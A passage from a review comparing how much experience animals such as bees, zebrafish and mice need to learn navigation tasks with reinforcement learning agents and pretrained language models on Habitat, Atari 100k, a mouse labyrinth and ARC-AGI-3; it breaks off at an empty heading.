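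Foucaud, Burns and Mery (2010), in *Use of Spatial Information and Search Strategies in a Water Maze Analog*, built a similar apparatus called the heat maze. Flies got better at reaching a safe zone whether the cues marking it were nearby or distant. With distant cues, they used the cues' orientation to find the zone, which shows that they had learned its location and were not just walking towards a visible mark. Their searches gradually became more spatially precise during training, whereas the ants could follow a route after two trips.

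Training in these arenas is short but repetitive. *A heuristic underlies the search for relief in Drosophila melanogaster* reports an experiment that trained 40 flies one at a time, each for 48 minutes, in 16 trials of three minutes. A vertical stripe marked a safe zone, and a horizontal stripe opposite it marked nothing. During the last two minutes of each trial, artificial activation of its taste neurons made the fly taste something bitter whenever it was outside the safe zone. The stripes swapped places at the start of every trial, so a fly could not succeed by returning to the same spot.

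Honeybees can also learn to find a safe spot in a hot arena from the visual panorama around them. Scheiner, Frantzmann and colleagues (2020) showed this in *A Novel Thermal-Visual Place Learning Paradigm for Honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, with the arena heated to 46°C. There was little room to motivate the bees more strongly with extra heat, because they die quickly above 48°C.

### Zebrafish

Researchers disagree about whether zebrafish larvae can learn places or patterns in their first week or so. According to Yang, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Contrast Modulates Operant Learning Responses in Larval Zebrafish*, an earlier team led by Valente found that one-week-old larvae could not learn to swim to the other half of an arena to avoid electric shocks. Yang and colleagues modified that experiment for larvae aged seven to ten days. They projected a pattern onto half of the floor and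 shocked any fish that stayed over it. After 20 minutes of training, they stopped the shocks and measured for 18 minutes whether the fish still avoided the pattern.

How many fish learned depended heavily on the pattern. When half of the floor was black and the rest was grey, 21 of 44 fish learned to avoid the black half. With a red and black checkerboard, 27 of 104 learned. With a slightly darker grey, or a black and white checkerboard with the same average brightness as the background, only about 3 per cent did. Roughly that many would pass by chance if the test for a "learner" used the conventional 5 per cent significance level, since about half of chance results would be in the right direction. So these larvae learned to avoid darkness but showed no sign of learning to avoid a texture.

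Santacà, Dadda and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and visual discrimination in newly hatched zebrafish*, trained larvae of about the same age to tell textures apart, using food instead of shocks. From day 8 to day 12 after fertilization, they fed 12 larvae twice a day next to one of two patterns, such as vertical bars rather than dots. Before each feeding, they measured for 90 minutes how much time the larvae spent near the rewarded pattern. Over the last three days the average was 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The larvae were already above chance on the first of those three days, after about five feedings.

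In four further experiments, also with 12 larvae each, the average was 73 per cent for red against green, 63 per cent for a triangle against a circle, 57 per cent for a figure against the same figure turned on its side, and 54 per cent for a figure against its mirror image. All four were significantly above chance, but the last two are so close to 50 per cent that the larvae's choices were hardly reliable. Santacà and colleagues say the larvae reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on colour and shape after ten rewarded trials, but the average they report for shape is lower than that.

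These studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Santacà and colleagues trained their larvae for days and tested whether the group average was above chance, while Yang and colleagues trained theirs for 20 minutes and tested whether each fish had learned. The first test would detect a weak preference shared by many larvae, but the second could easily miss it. Young larvae can evidently learn something about what they see, but how quickly depends on what they have to learn and how the experimenter tests for it.

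The larvae seemed to learn faster than adults. Adult zebrafish given the same images and food rewards took five to six days at 12 trials a day, or 60 to 72 trials, to reach a similar level. But each larval trial included at least 90 minutes with the patterns, so five trials gave a larva more than seven hours of exposure. Santacà and colleagues also suggest that a missed meal matters much more to a larva than to an adult, which can go without food for days. If so, the larvae may have learned faster because they were hungrier. Whatever the reason, the larvae, with about 100,000 neurons, did not need more trials than adults, whose brains are much larger.

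Adult zebrafish have been given a wider range of tests. Koyama, Hosomi and colleagues (2021), in *Involvement of Cerebellar Neural Circuits in Active Avoidance Conditioning in Zebrafish*, put single fish in a tank with two compartments. A green light came on, and ten seconds later the fish got an electric shock unless it had swum to the other compartment. None of the 43 fish crossed in time on the first trial, so their existing behavior did not solve the task. To pass a session, a fish had to cross in time on 8 out of 10 consecutive trials, within a limit of 60 trials. It had to pass three sessions in a row and then a final one with the light but no shocks.

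Of the 43 fish, 22 succeeded. They took an average of 32.5 trials in the first session, 20.4 in the second and 13.6 in the third, or about 67 in total before the final test. These counts measure how quickly a fish learns that a signal predicts a shock. The task involves very little navigation, because the fish can only go to the other compartment.

Islam, Torigoe and colleagues (2024), in *Adult zebrafish can learn Morris water maze-like tasks*, tested fish on a task closer to navigation. They fixed each fish's head in place, surrounded it with screens and let it steer through a virtual arena by moving its tail. The fish received mild shocks until it reached an invisible safe zone, which it could locate using six coloured pillars outside the arena. Each trial lasted two minutes and started from one of four random places, so the same sequence of movements would not work every time. A trial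 counted as a success if the fish stayed in the zone for five seconds.

After up to three days of training, 14 of 27 fish qualified as learners. The shocked fish succeeded more often than 10 control fish that got no shocks, but the control fish had no reason to look for the zone. The shocked fish also swam faster, so some of the difference may come from moving around more. Better evidence of learning is that successful paths became straighter on the second and third days and that the learners reached the zone sooner on the third. But the fish were also getting used to steering with their heads held still, so these improvements don't measure learning to find the zone alone.

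### The animals that drop out

The average of 32.5 trials in Koyama and colleagues' experiment includes only the fish that learned. If each of the 21 other fish counted as having used all 60 trials in the first session, the average would rise to about 46. The true average could be lower, because some of these fish passed the first session and failed later, or far higher, because a fish that has not learned in 60 trials might need hundreds or never learn. A bad week or a bad batch of fish is unlikely to explain the failures, because untreated control groups in the same laboratory's other experiments had similar success rates, between 44 and 55 per cent.

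The share of animals excluded can be even larger. In *Zebrafish capable of generating future state prediction error show improved active avoidance*, Torigoe, Islam and colleagues (2021) trained head-fixed adult fish in virtual reality to swim forward when the walls were blue and stay put when they were red. Of 129 fish, 45 reached 80 per cent success on both tasks. The researchers kept only the 32 that did so again in the next session and had usable brain recordings, a quarter of the original number. These fish needed about 22 "go" trials and 16 "no-go" trials on average. The no-go figure is a poor measure of learning, because tethered fish tend to stop moving anyway and so did well on those trials from the start.

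Selecting the best learners was reasonable for a study of what happens in the brain once a fish has learned, but it is misleading to quote their trial count as a measure of how fast the species learns. Yang and colleagues also excluded any fish that were motionless for more than 5 per cent of the recording, before looking at whether they had learned.

The bee experiments lose animals less obviously. Researchers can displace a bee after its first flight only if they catch it when it comes back, so they never test the bees that fail to return. Degen, Hovestadt and colleagues recorded 48 flights by foragers whose hives they had moved about two kilometres, and 26 of these flights did not end at the hive. The missing bees had probably flown back to where their hive used to stand, although nobody checked. Three foragers that returned from one flight were then released from two different sites each,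 and they found their way home every time in three to seven minutes. This is a good result, but the test included only bees that had already found the new hive once.

An artificial agent's learning curve normally includes its failed attempts, and a fair comparison would include the animals' failures too. One way to do this would be to report the share of all animals that reach the criterion by each trial, just as one can report the share of a machine's training runs that succeed by each step. By this measure, half of Koyama and colleagues' zebrafish never reach the criterion, while all 14 ants reach it after two trips home.

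### Natural and unnatural tasks

Animals seem to learn fastest when the task resembles one their ancestors had to solve. Young honeybees die if they can't find their hive again, and most of those tested could find it after one flight. Zebrafish ancestors never had to swim over a wedge when a green lamp came on, and about half of the fish tested never learned to do it. Santacà and colleagues make the same argument for bees that learn to associate a flower with nectar after one or a few visits. A plant that has nectar now will probably still have it in a few hours, so a bee benefits from learning quickly.

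The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but weak. Natural tasks also tend to be simpler, the animals are often freer to move, and failure has worse consequences for them. The garden ants could have had trouble with alternating turns because such routes are lacking in nature or because they had more to remember. Bees learned the safe spot in the heated arena, even though it is an unnatural place for them. Following a five-feeder route is close to what a bumblebee does every day, but the bees that settled on one took 17 bouts or more. A proper test would keep the amount of information and the motivation the same and change only how familiar the task was to the species.

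Counting trials instead of time also exaggerates the difference between quick and slow learners. A young bee learns the surroundings of its hive in one trial, while an adult zebrafish that learns to cross the tank takes over 30. But the bee's trial lasts more than eight minutes and the fish finishes all its trials in less than half an hour, so the fish takes only two or three times as long.

The table gives the number needed in the unit each experimenter counted, along with how many animals succeeded.

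| Task | Animal | Unit | Number needed | Who succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get home after displacement | Young honeybee | Short orientation flight | 1 | 11 of 13 attempts | Degen and colleagues (2016) |
| Get home after displacement | Young honeybee | Long orientation flight | 1 | 40 of 50 attempts | Degen and colleagues (2016) |
| Head home from 70–165 metres, out of sight of the hive's landmarks | Honeybee forager at a new site | Orientation flight | 1 | The group on average; young bees failed | Capaldi and Dyer |
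| Bring back pollen | Bumblebee | Trip from the nest | 10 or fewer | 27 of 30 bees | Osborne and colleagues |
| Make a direct trip to a known place | Bumblebee | Exploratory flight | 3–8 | 4 of 4 bees | Woodgate and colleagues (2016) |
| Visit all five feeders | Bumblebee | Foraging bout | 4–6 | 4 of 6 bees | Woodgate and colleagues (2017) |
| Visit feeders in the same order three times running | Bumblebee | Foraging bout | 17–34 | 4 of 6 bees | Woodgate and colleagues (2017) |
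| Retrace a route home by sight | Ant | Walk home | 2 or fewer | 14 of 14 ants | *CATER* |
| Prefer a pattern that predicts food | Zebrafish larva | Feeding, after 90 minutes with the patterns | About 5 | The group of 12 on average | Santacà and colleagues |
| Avoid a black floor | Zebrafish larva | 20-minute shock session | 1 | 21 of 44 fish | Yang and colleagues |
| Cross the tank when a light comes on | Adult zebrafish | Trial of up to 15 seconds | 32.5 on average in the first session | 22 of 43 fish | Koyama and colleagues |
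| Swim or stay, depending on colour | Adult zebrafish | Trial of about 10 seconds | About 38 on average | 45 of 129 fish | Torigoe and colleagues |
| Find an invisible safe zone in virtual reality | Adult zebrafish | Day of two-minute trials | 1–3 | 14 of 27 fish | Islam and colleagues |

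## How much experience reinforcement learning agents need to navigate

Researchers count an artificial agent's experience in steps. The best-known counts for navigation come from point-goal navigation, a task in which an agent has to reach given coordinates in a building it has never seen. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) presented a fast simulator for this task, and an annual competition then made the task a standard test.

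### The Habitat task

The agent is a virtual cylinder, 1.5 metres tall and 20 centimetres wide, which moves through three-dimensional scans of real buildings. It starts at a random place with a goal such as "5 metres forward and 2 metres right". Depending on the experiment, it has a colour camera, a depth sensor that measures how far away things are, both, or neither. Every agent also has a perfect position sensor and compass, so it always has the straight-line distance and direction to the goal. Path integration gives an ant roughly the same information, but with errors that build up as it travels. The agent has no map of the walls and doors.

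At each step the agent takes one of four actions: turn left by 10 degrees, turn right by 10 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal, and fails if it stops anywhere else or uses up 500 actions. This limit is generous, since the longest routes are 30 metres, which takes 120 forward moves plus some turns. The agent always moves exactly as instructed, which is one reason such agents can fail on real robots.

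Researchers report two scores. The success rate is the share of trials in which the agent stops at the goal. SPL, or success weighted by path length, also takes account of detours. A failed trial scores 0 and a successful one scores

*l* / max(*p*, *l*)

where *l* is the length of the shortest route and *p* is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that walks 12.5 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.8. If it does this in half of its trials and fails in the rest, its SPL is 0.4. An agent can only reach an SPL of 1 by taking the shortest route every time, through buildings it doesn't know.

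### From 75 million steps to 2.5 billion

Savva and colleagues trained their agents for 75 million steps, 15 times as many as earlier studies had used. The agent with a colour camera then succeeded in 64 per cent of trials in unfamiliar buildings, with an SPL of 0.46. An agent with no vision, which used its position sensor and tended to follow walls, succeeded in 62 per cent, so the camera added almost nothing. The agent with only a depth sensor succeeded in 89 per cent, with an SPL of 0.79.

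A conventional mapping program, which needs no training, succeeded in 62 per cent of trials. The depth agent overtook it after about 10 million steps. If Savva and colleagues had stopped at 5 million, as an earlier comparison had, they would also have concluded that the conventional program was better.

The depth agent was still improving at 75 million steps, so Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained for 2.5 billion. *DD-PPO* spreads the PPO algorithm over many graphics processors. Each processor runs four simulated agents in different buildings, collects up to 128 steps from each, and works out how to adjust the network. The processors then average their adjustments, so every copy of the network stays identical. Some buildings take much longer to simulate than others, so once 60 per cent of the processors have finished collecting, the rest stop and use the steps they have.

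The best agent succeeded in 99.7 per cent of trials in the validation buildings, with an SPL of 0.969, and in 98.0 per cent on the competition's hidden test. Other researchers later reached perfect performance by training on more and better scans, according to *An Efficient Insect-inspired Approach for Visual Point-goal Navigation* (Lu and Webb, 2026). That paper tests a far less compute-intensive agent modelled on insect brains.

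At one step per second without a break, 2.5 billion steps would take about 79 years, and 75 million would take 2.4 years. The longer run contained at least 5 million trials, since a trial lasts at most 500 steps, and the computers completed it in under three days. The agent reached 90 per cent of its peak performance within 100 million steps, or about 3.2 years, but kept improving for more than a billion, so much of its experience went into the last improvements.

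A bee learns one landscape from its learning flight, whereas the agent learned how to get around buildings in general. After training, it needs no further experience to find its way through a new building. The agent's training is therefore closer to the bee's evolution than to the learning a bee does in its lifetime. Agents meta-trained to adapt quickly extend this division between prior training and later learning.

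The position sensor and compass also give the agent a large head start. When Wijmans and colleagues removed them in 2019 and left only the colour camera, the agent had an SPL of 0 after 100 million steps and only 0.15 after 2.5 billion, or 79 years of practice. Insects have brain circuits for tracking heading and distance, and this agent had no equivalent.

### Why training from scratch is slow

An untrained agent almost never reaches the goal. Suppose the goal is 5 metres straight ahead and the agent picks each of the four actions with equal probability. It needs at least 20 forward moves before it stops, but the probability of not choosing "stop" in 20 actions is 0.75^20, or about 0.3 per cent. In nearly all the trials that lasted that long, the agent would wander off in the wrong direction. Savva and colleagues made the task easier for their random agent by having it stop automatically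 at the goal, and it still succeeded in only 3 per cent of trials.

Because success is so rare at first, researchers use reward shaping, which means giving small rewards for progress. Savva and colleagues used

*r*ₜ = *d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ − 0.01

where *d*ₜ is the length of the shortest walkable route to the goal after step *t*. The agent got an extra 10 when it reached the goal. A forward move along the best route therefore earns 0.24, a turn costs 0.01, and a move directly away from the goal costs 0.26. The agent now learns something from every step, including those in failed trials.

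Over a trial, the progress terms add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, so walking in circles earns no progress reward. An agent that covers a 10-metre route in 51 steps collects about 10 for progress and 10 for success, minus 0.51 for time, or 19.5 in total. In 400 steps it would still collect 16. The shaping mainly changes when the reward arrives, which makes it much easier to work out which actions earned it.

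But *d*ₜ gives the agent information it could not get from its own sensors, because the simulator needs a complete map of the building to calculate it. Suppose the goal is 2 metres away behind a wall, and the route through the nearest door is 12 metres long. A step towards the wall brings the agent closer to the goal in a straight line, but if it leads away from the door, the reward is negative. This is like having a guide who knows the building and says "warmer" or "colder" after every step. The agent doesn't get these hints in the tests, but by then it has had millions or billions of them about which kinds of opening lead somewhere. A bee has no similar help on its first flight, although it could use path integration to track whether it was getting closer to the hive in a straight line. The step counts for Habitat therefore understate how much experience an agent would need if it had only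 its own senses and a reward at the end.

Savva and colleagues also found a sign that scarce reward slows learning. Depth agents trained in Gibson, a set of mostly smaller buildings, had an SPL of 0.68 when tested in the larger buildings of Matterport3D, while those trained in Matterport3D itself scored 0.54. Savva and colleagues think this is because an agent exploring at random comes across reward more often in a small building.

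The agent also has to learn to see while it learns to move. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and the network has to learn which of them matter. It gets no labels for walls or doors, and can only learn to recognise them through their effect on reward. A depth image is much easier to use because it shows free space directly, which probably explains most of the difference between the depth agent's 89 per cent success rate and the colour agent's 64 per cent. After 75 million steps, the agent with both sensors reached only 80 per cent, although it could have matched the depth agent by learning to ignore the colours.

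Poor design accounts for some of the experience these agents need. Wijmans, Essa and Batra (2020), in *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget*, kept training at 75 million steps but used a deeper image network and better training settings. The colour-camera agent's success rate in validation buildings rose from 69 to 82 per cent.

Engineers have also had little reason to limit the number of simulated steps. Wijmans, Essa and Batra argue that in simulation, a method that doubles the number of steps but cuts the computation to a sixth is better. So 2.5 billion steps is what one team had the computing power to run and thought worthwhile. If steps had been scarce, the team would have tried harder to use fewer.

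### Agents that need fewer steps

An agent can use fewer real steps by practising in a predicted world. DreamerV3, the agent introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code and the reward that follow an action. It then trains its policy on sequences it has predicted, so a small amount of real experience can support a great deal of practice. The quality of this practice depends on how accurate the predictions are, and making them takes extra computation.

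Researchers usually compare such agents on Atari 100k, the same 26 games and 100,000 steps per game that Schwarzer and colleagues used. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) gives the usual way of putting all the games on one scale:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On the human-normalized scale, random play scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists Breakout scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports that DreamerV3 scored 10, or 0.29 after normalization. The same calculation gives 0.13 for Alien and 6.8 for Boxing. One easy game can raise the average a lot, so researchers often use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results.

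Agents can also do well without a predicted world. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) combined five copies of BBF, the agent from *Bigger, Better, Faster*, by averaging their estimates of how good each action is. The interquartile mean score rose from 0.84 for a single copy to 0.96, but training took eight times the computation. Making one copy five times larger instead lowered the score to 0.72. Both agents made only two updates per step to save computing time, so the scores are below what BBF reached with eight. As of mid-2025, EfficientZero V2 held the record. It searches through possible future moves before choosing each action.

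All of these agents learn each game from scratch, but their efficiency may not carry over fully to navigation. As Feigenbaum and colleagues note, the 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory, but finding a way through an unknown building requires both.

Some robots have learned from scratch in the real world, where training can't run faster than real time. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine reported in *A Walk in the Park* (2022) that a four-legged robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues used a version of Dreamer to train a four-legged robot to roll off its back, stand up and walk in an hour, and a small wheeled robot to reach a goal using only camera images. The wheeled robot's task resembles an insect's more closely than Habitat does, because the robot had to learn one place. But that place was much smaller than a bee's surroundings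 and had one fixed goal.

### Pretrained agents and ARC-AGI-3

An agent can also start a new task with what it learned on earlier ones. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues removed the position sensor and compass from an agent that had learned point-goal navigation, then trained it on two new tasks: getting as far as possible from its starting point and visiting as many places as possible. It learned both much faster than an agent that started from scratch. An image network trained on navigation also helped far more than one trained on ordinary photographs, so the agent had learned something about moving through buildings as well as how to see. The new tasks therefore took less additional experience, but the agent's total experience still includes its original training.

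Large language models take this much further, because their pretraining covers more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that Chollet (2026) introduced in March, tests how quickly such systems can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of small video games with no instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of the actions it may take. It has to work out the rules and the goal for itself, without the shaped reward that guides agents in Habitat.

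An agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes tests on about 500 members of the public who had not seen the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. The ratio of the baseline to the agent's actions is squared, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Only actions that affect the game count, and reasoning and calculation do not, so the benchmark measures sample efficiency in actions and ignores compute efficiency.

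A 2025 contest on an early version of the games showed why the score needs to count actions. The winning program, StochasticGoose, used brute force, trying the actions that changed the picture. According to podcast host Tim Scarfe, its performance collapsed when the organisers began scoring efficiency.

When the full benchmark appeared, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent on 9 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent on 24 July, GPT-6 Astra at 99.95 per cent at the start of September, and GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent in November. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is demanding because it leaves out people who gave up on a level, just as many zebrafish studies leave out the fish that never learned.

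These scores depend heavily on how much an agent can remember. Under ARC Prize's standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. It scored 99.9 per cent when it could also keep its earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score seems fairer for comparison with people, since the human players could remember their reasoning between moves.

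How an agent uses its experience matters too. Zeng and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. This way, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99 per cent on the public games. Astra also built compact models of the games in its notes, using a shorthand it made up. These models are similar to DreamerV3's predicted world, but DreamerV3 has to learn its predictions from 100,000 steps, while a pretrained model can guess a rule from a few moves and test it.

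*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that learned the games in a similar way. It ran an open language model on a single graphics processor, without internet access, and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The network's connection strengths did not change in response to the test games. The system kept everything it learned about a game in its working context and in files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts.

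The table shows how much experience each agent got on its task and what it had learned beforehand.

| Agent | Task | Experience on the task | Result | Earlier learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-camera agent, Savva and colleagues | Unfamiliar buildings, with position sensor | 75 million steps | 64% success | None |
| Depth agent, Wijmans and colleagues (2019) | The same | 2.5 billion steps | 99.7% success | None |
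| Colour-camera agent, Wijmans and colleagues (2019) | Unfamiliar buildings, no position sensor | 2.5 billion steps | SPL of 0.15 | None |
| Five copies of BBF, Feigenbaum and colleagues | Atari 100k | 100,000 steps per game | 0.96 of human level | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-3 | About half as many actions per level as people | 99.9% with its reasoning kept | Language-model pretraining |
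| Open-model agent, Frieder | ARC-AGI-3 | Play within a nine-hour limit for the whole test | 75.56 | Language-model pretraining |

The pretrained systems can now learn some new tasks in fewer steps than a person needs, but that doesn't mean they would navigate as well as a bee. ARC-AGI-3 games are two-dimensional and fully predictable, with clean images and a short list of actions. A flying insect has to cope with wind, changing light and a view that shifts as it moves.

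These results also don't show how much pretraining contributed, since no comparable system learned ARC-AGI-3 without it. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of non-interactive puzzles, allows a rough comparison. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small model trained from scratch scored 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Frieder's pretrained system scored 87.22 per cent. The two systems also differ in size and design, so pretraining may account for only part of the gap.

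## Animals and artificial agents on the same navigation tasks

A bee flying home over farmland and an agent crossing a simulated building face different problems, so part of the gap in their sample efficiency may come from the task rather than the learner. Testing both on the same task would remove that doubt, but few researchers have done so. The clearest case is a maze that mice, people and AI agents have all explored. Insects have not been tested in the Habitat simulator, but Lu and Webb tested an agent modelled on the insect brain there, so its scores can be compared with those of agents that trained for millions of steps.

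Other comparisons are less useful here. For example, *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) presents winning entries to the Mouse vs. AI competition, which is about robust vision and how closely artificial networks match a mouse's brain, not speed of learning.

### Mice in a dark maze

Mice have roughly 70 million neurons, at least 70 times as many as a honeybee, but they belong in the comparison because researchers have run mice, people and artificial agents through versions of one maze and counted the same reward for all of them. The size of the mouse brain may also matter less than it seems. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) tested mutant mice that lack both regions, which biologists usually credit with fast learning. These mice still learned a complex route through a labyrinth, but they learned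 it later because they explored less efficiently.

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed the maze used in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. A tunnel leads from the mouse's cage into opaque corridors that fork six times, so 63 T-junctions lead to 64 dead ends. One dead end has a spout that gives a drop of water when the mouse pokes it and then shuts off for 90 seconds. All the junctions at a given depth have the same shape, and the mouse explores in darkness. The researchers filmed 20 mice in infrared, each alone in the apparatus for seven hours of one night. Ten of the mice were thirsty. The researchers excluded one of the other ten because it barely entered the maze.

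All ten thirsty mice found the water within 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Early on, a walk from the entrance to the water could take hundreds of steps, although the shortest route is six. A step is a move from one junction or dead end to the next. After about ten rewards, the rate of wrong turns fell to roughly 37 per cent of its starting level, and late in the night about three-quarters of the walks took the shortest route.

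A perfect walk requires six correct choices among three options each, which is 6 × log₂3, or about 9.5 bits. Rosenberg and colleagues compare this with a standard laboratory task in which a mouse turns a wheel left or right depending on where a light appears. That rule contains one bit of information, and a mouse may need 5,000 rewards to learn it. Per reward, the mice in the labyrinth learned about 5,000 times as much. The labyrinth's tunnels are closer to a mouse's natural surroundings than a steering wheel is, so this fits the pattern among bees and zebrafish of learning natural tasks faster.

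Counting only rewards makes the mice look like especially fast learners. A mouse makes about 2,000 moves between junctions in an hour, so it probably made a thousand or more moves while earning its first ten rewards. Zheng and colleagues infer from computer models of their own mice that much of the learning happens before the mouse finds any reward, while it is building a model of the maze.

The mice also got home without practice. On its first trip, a typical mouse went to a dead end, wandered, and then walked straight out through six junctions. Path integration alone can't explain this, because these first walks home began from 13 different places, and from each one a mouse that simply headed towards the exit would have run into another dead end. Scent marks can't fully explain the route to the water either. When Rosenberg and colleagues rotated the maze 180 degrees, three of four experienced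 mice reached the water before visiting the place where a scent trail would now have led them.

Some of the mice's speed probably comes from innate habits. At a junction, mice prefer going forward to turning back, and they tend to alternate left and right turns. All 19 mice had nearly identical preferences, which Rosenberg and colleagues suggest may be genetic. The average mouse needed about 83 dead-end visits to find half of the dead ends, compared with 32 for a perfect explorer and about 139 for one that chose at random at every junction. A simulated walker with the mice's turning preferences but no memory of places was about 87 per cent as efficient as the mice.

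### People and AI agents in the same maze

Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, rebuilt the labyrinth as a computer game. Seventeen people played it online in first person. They moved at 1.5 tiles a second and could see only 1.5 tiles ahead, to imitate a mouse feeling its way in the dark. They earned money for reaching the water's location and the home cage in turn. In an hour, people collected an average of 16.4 rewards, compared with 18.6 for the mice in the 2021 experiment.

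This comparison controls for the layout, the place of the reward, the length of the session and, roughly, how far ahead each learner could sense, but not for how fast rewards could come. The spout's 90-second pause limited a mouse to about 40 rewards an hour, while a person had to walk home before earning another. People also brought knowledge of mazes with them, and some slowed themselves down by following the wall. The similar totals are therefore partly coincidence. The first trip gives better evidence that mice and people learned alike, because both got home faster than they had found the reward. Mice took 8.1 minutes to find it and 4.5 to get home, and people took 6.4 and 1.8.

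Guimarães and colleagues then tested two artificial agents in a simplified version of the maze, and neither collected any rewards. At each step, each agent observed only whether there was a wall, a reward or nothing in front of it, behind it and on either side. It could step forwards or backwards or turn by 90 degrees. One agent was a small version of DQN, the algorithm that learned to play Atari games. The other was o1-mini, an OpenAI language model from 2024, which received its observations as text along with the history of its moves.

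The DQN's failure is weak evidence about learning speed. A basic DQN chooses each action from its current observation alone, and most junctions look the same from inside the maze. If it can't tell two junctions apart, it can't learn to turn left at one and right at the other, however long it trains. A mouse can remember its recent turns. o1-mini also had its history and could in principle have worked out where it was, so its failure is stronger evidence, though only about that model.

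Guimarães and colleagues then gave both agents exact coordinates and a compass heading, to stand in for path integration. The DQN learned the best route after 100,000 steps, which took one minute on one graphics processor. o1-mini collected a few rewards in 600 steps, which the team ranks below the average for mice and people over a similar time. The run ended there because the history had reached the model's input limit. Those 600 steps took about seven hours and cost $15.

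A person moving at 1.5 tiles a second covers at most 5,400 tiles in an hour. If the tiles were the same size in both versions of the maze, the DQN used nearly 19 times as many steps as a person could take in the whole session, and many people had learned the route well before the end. The gap would then be a factor of tens, not the thousands or millions that comparing bee flights with Habitat steps suggests. The DQN was given its exact position, which people and mice had to work out, but it started with random connection strengths and without a mouse's habits or a person's experience of mazes.

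The o1-mini result is harder to interpret because the run was too short to show how quickly the model would have learned with room for a longer history. On the same assumption, a person would cover 600 tiles in under seven minutes, and people took 6.4 minutes on average just to reach the reward for the first time.

### Why simple planning solves the maze

Guimarães and colleagues note that existing algorithms can easily solve this version of the maze by exploiting its grid structure. Their example is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1991. A Dyna agent records where each action led from each place and whether it brought a reward. Between real moves, it replays these records many times and updates its estimates of how good each action is, so one visit to the water can improve its choices along the whole known route. A DQN also replays stored experience, but it has to train a network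 through many small adjustments, whereas a Dyna table can hold a correct entry after a single visit.

This works because nothing in the simulated maze is random, the position signal is exact and there are few places to record. The maze has 126 corridors connecting its 127 junctions and dead ends, so an agent that walked every corridor once in each direction would have a complete map after 252 moves. It could then calculate the shortest route to the water. A mouse makes 252 moves in about eight minutes. The DQN took 100,000 steps because it learned without these assumptions, so its step count doesn't show a limit on what machines can do in the maze.

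Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, measured the benefit of planning in a grid world where the agent senses only adjacent squares and estimates its position by path integration. An agent that remembered what it had sensed and planned routes needed up to 20 times fewer steps to reach food than one that mixed random moves with moves towards the food. The advantage grew with the size of the grid and the number of barriers, but held only if the barriers did not change too much from day to day and errors in position stayed small. Real burrows and fields meet these conditions less well, which is why Guimarães and colleagues plan to add continuous, noisy surroundings to their maze before releasing it as a public benchmark.

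Researchers can also train an agent to acquire such assumptions instead of building them in. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, meta-trained a small transformer on many tree-shaped mazes with some branches missing, then tested it on the complete tree that the mice had explored. During the test, its weights stayed fixed, and it had to choose the best action from a given place using a record of up to several hundred steps from a walker with mouse-like turning habits. Once the record contained a few rewards, the transformer did better than a DQN and a simpler table-based learner trained on the same record.

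This is a cleaner comparison than the one between mice and a DQN, because every learner got identical experience and only their learning methods and earlier training differed. The transformer had learned that the best move in a tree-shaped maze is usually a step back towards the entrance, which is true at all but six of the 127 places here, so it stepped back by default. But every place had its own code, so the transformer never had to tell identical junctions apart as a mouse does. Its earlier training also included the correct action for each example, which no mouse gets.

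The amount of exploration also matters. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent in the same tree that learned to predict the result of each move. At each exploratory step, it had a fixed probability of switching to a direct search for reward. It reached the water fastest when that probability was 2.5 to 5 per cent. Agents that switched more often learned less accurate maps, and many failed to learn where the water was. The thirsty mice likewise spent most of their time in the maze exploring (84 per cent), and continued long after they had mastered the route.

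### Newer language models

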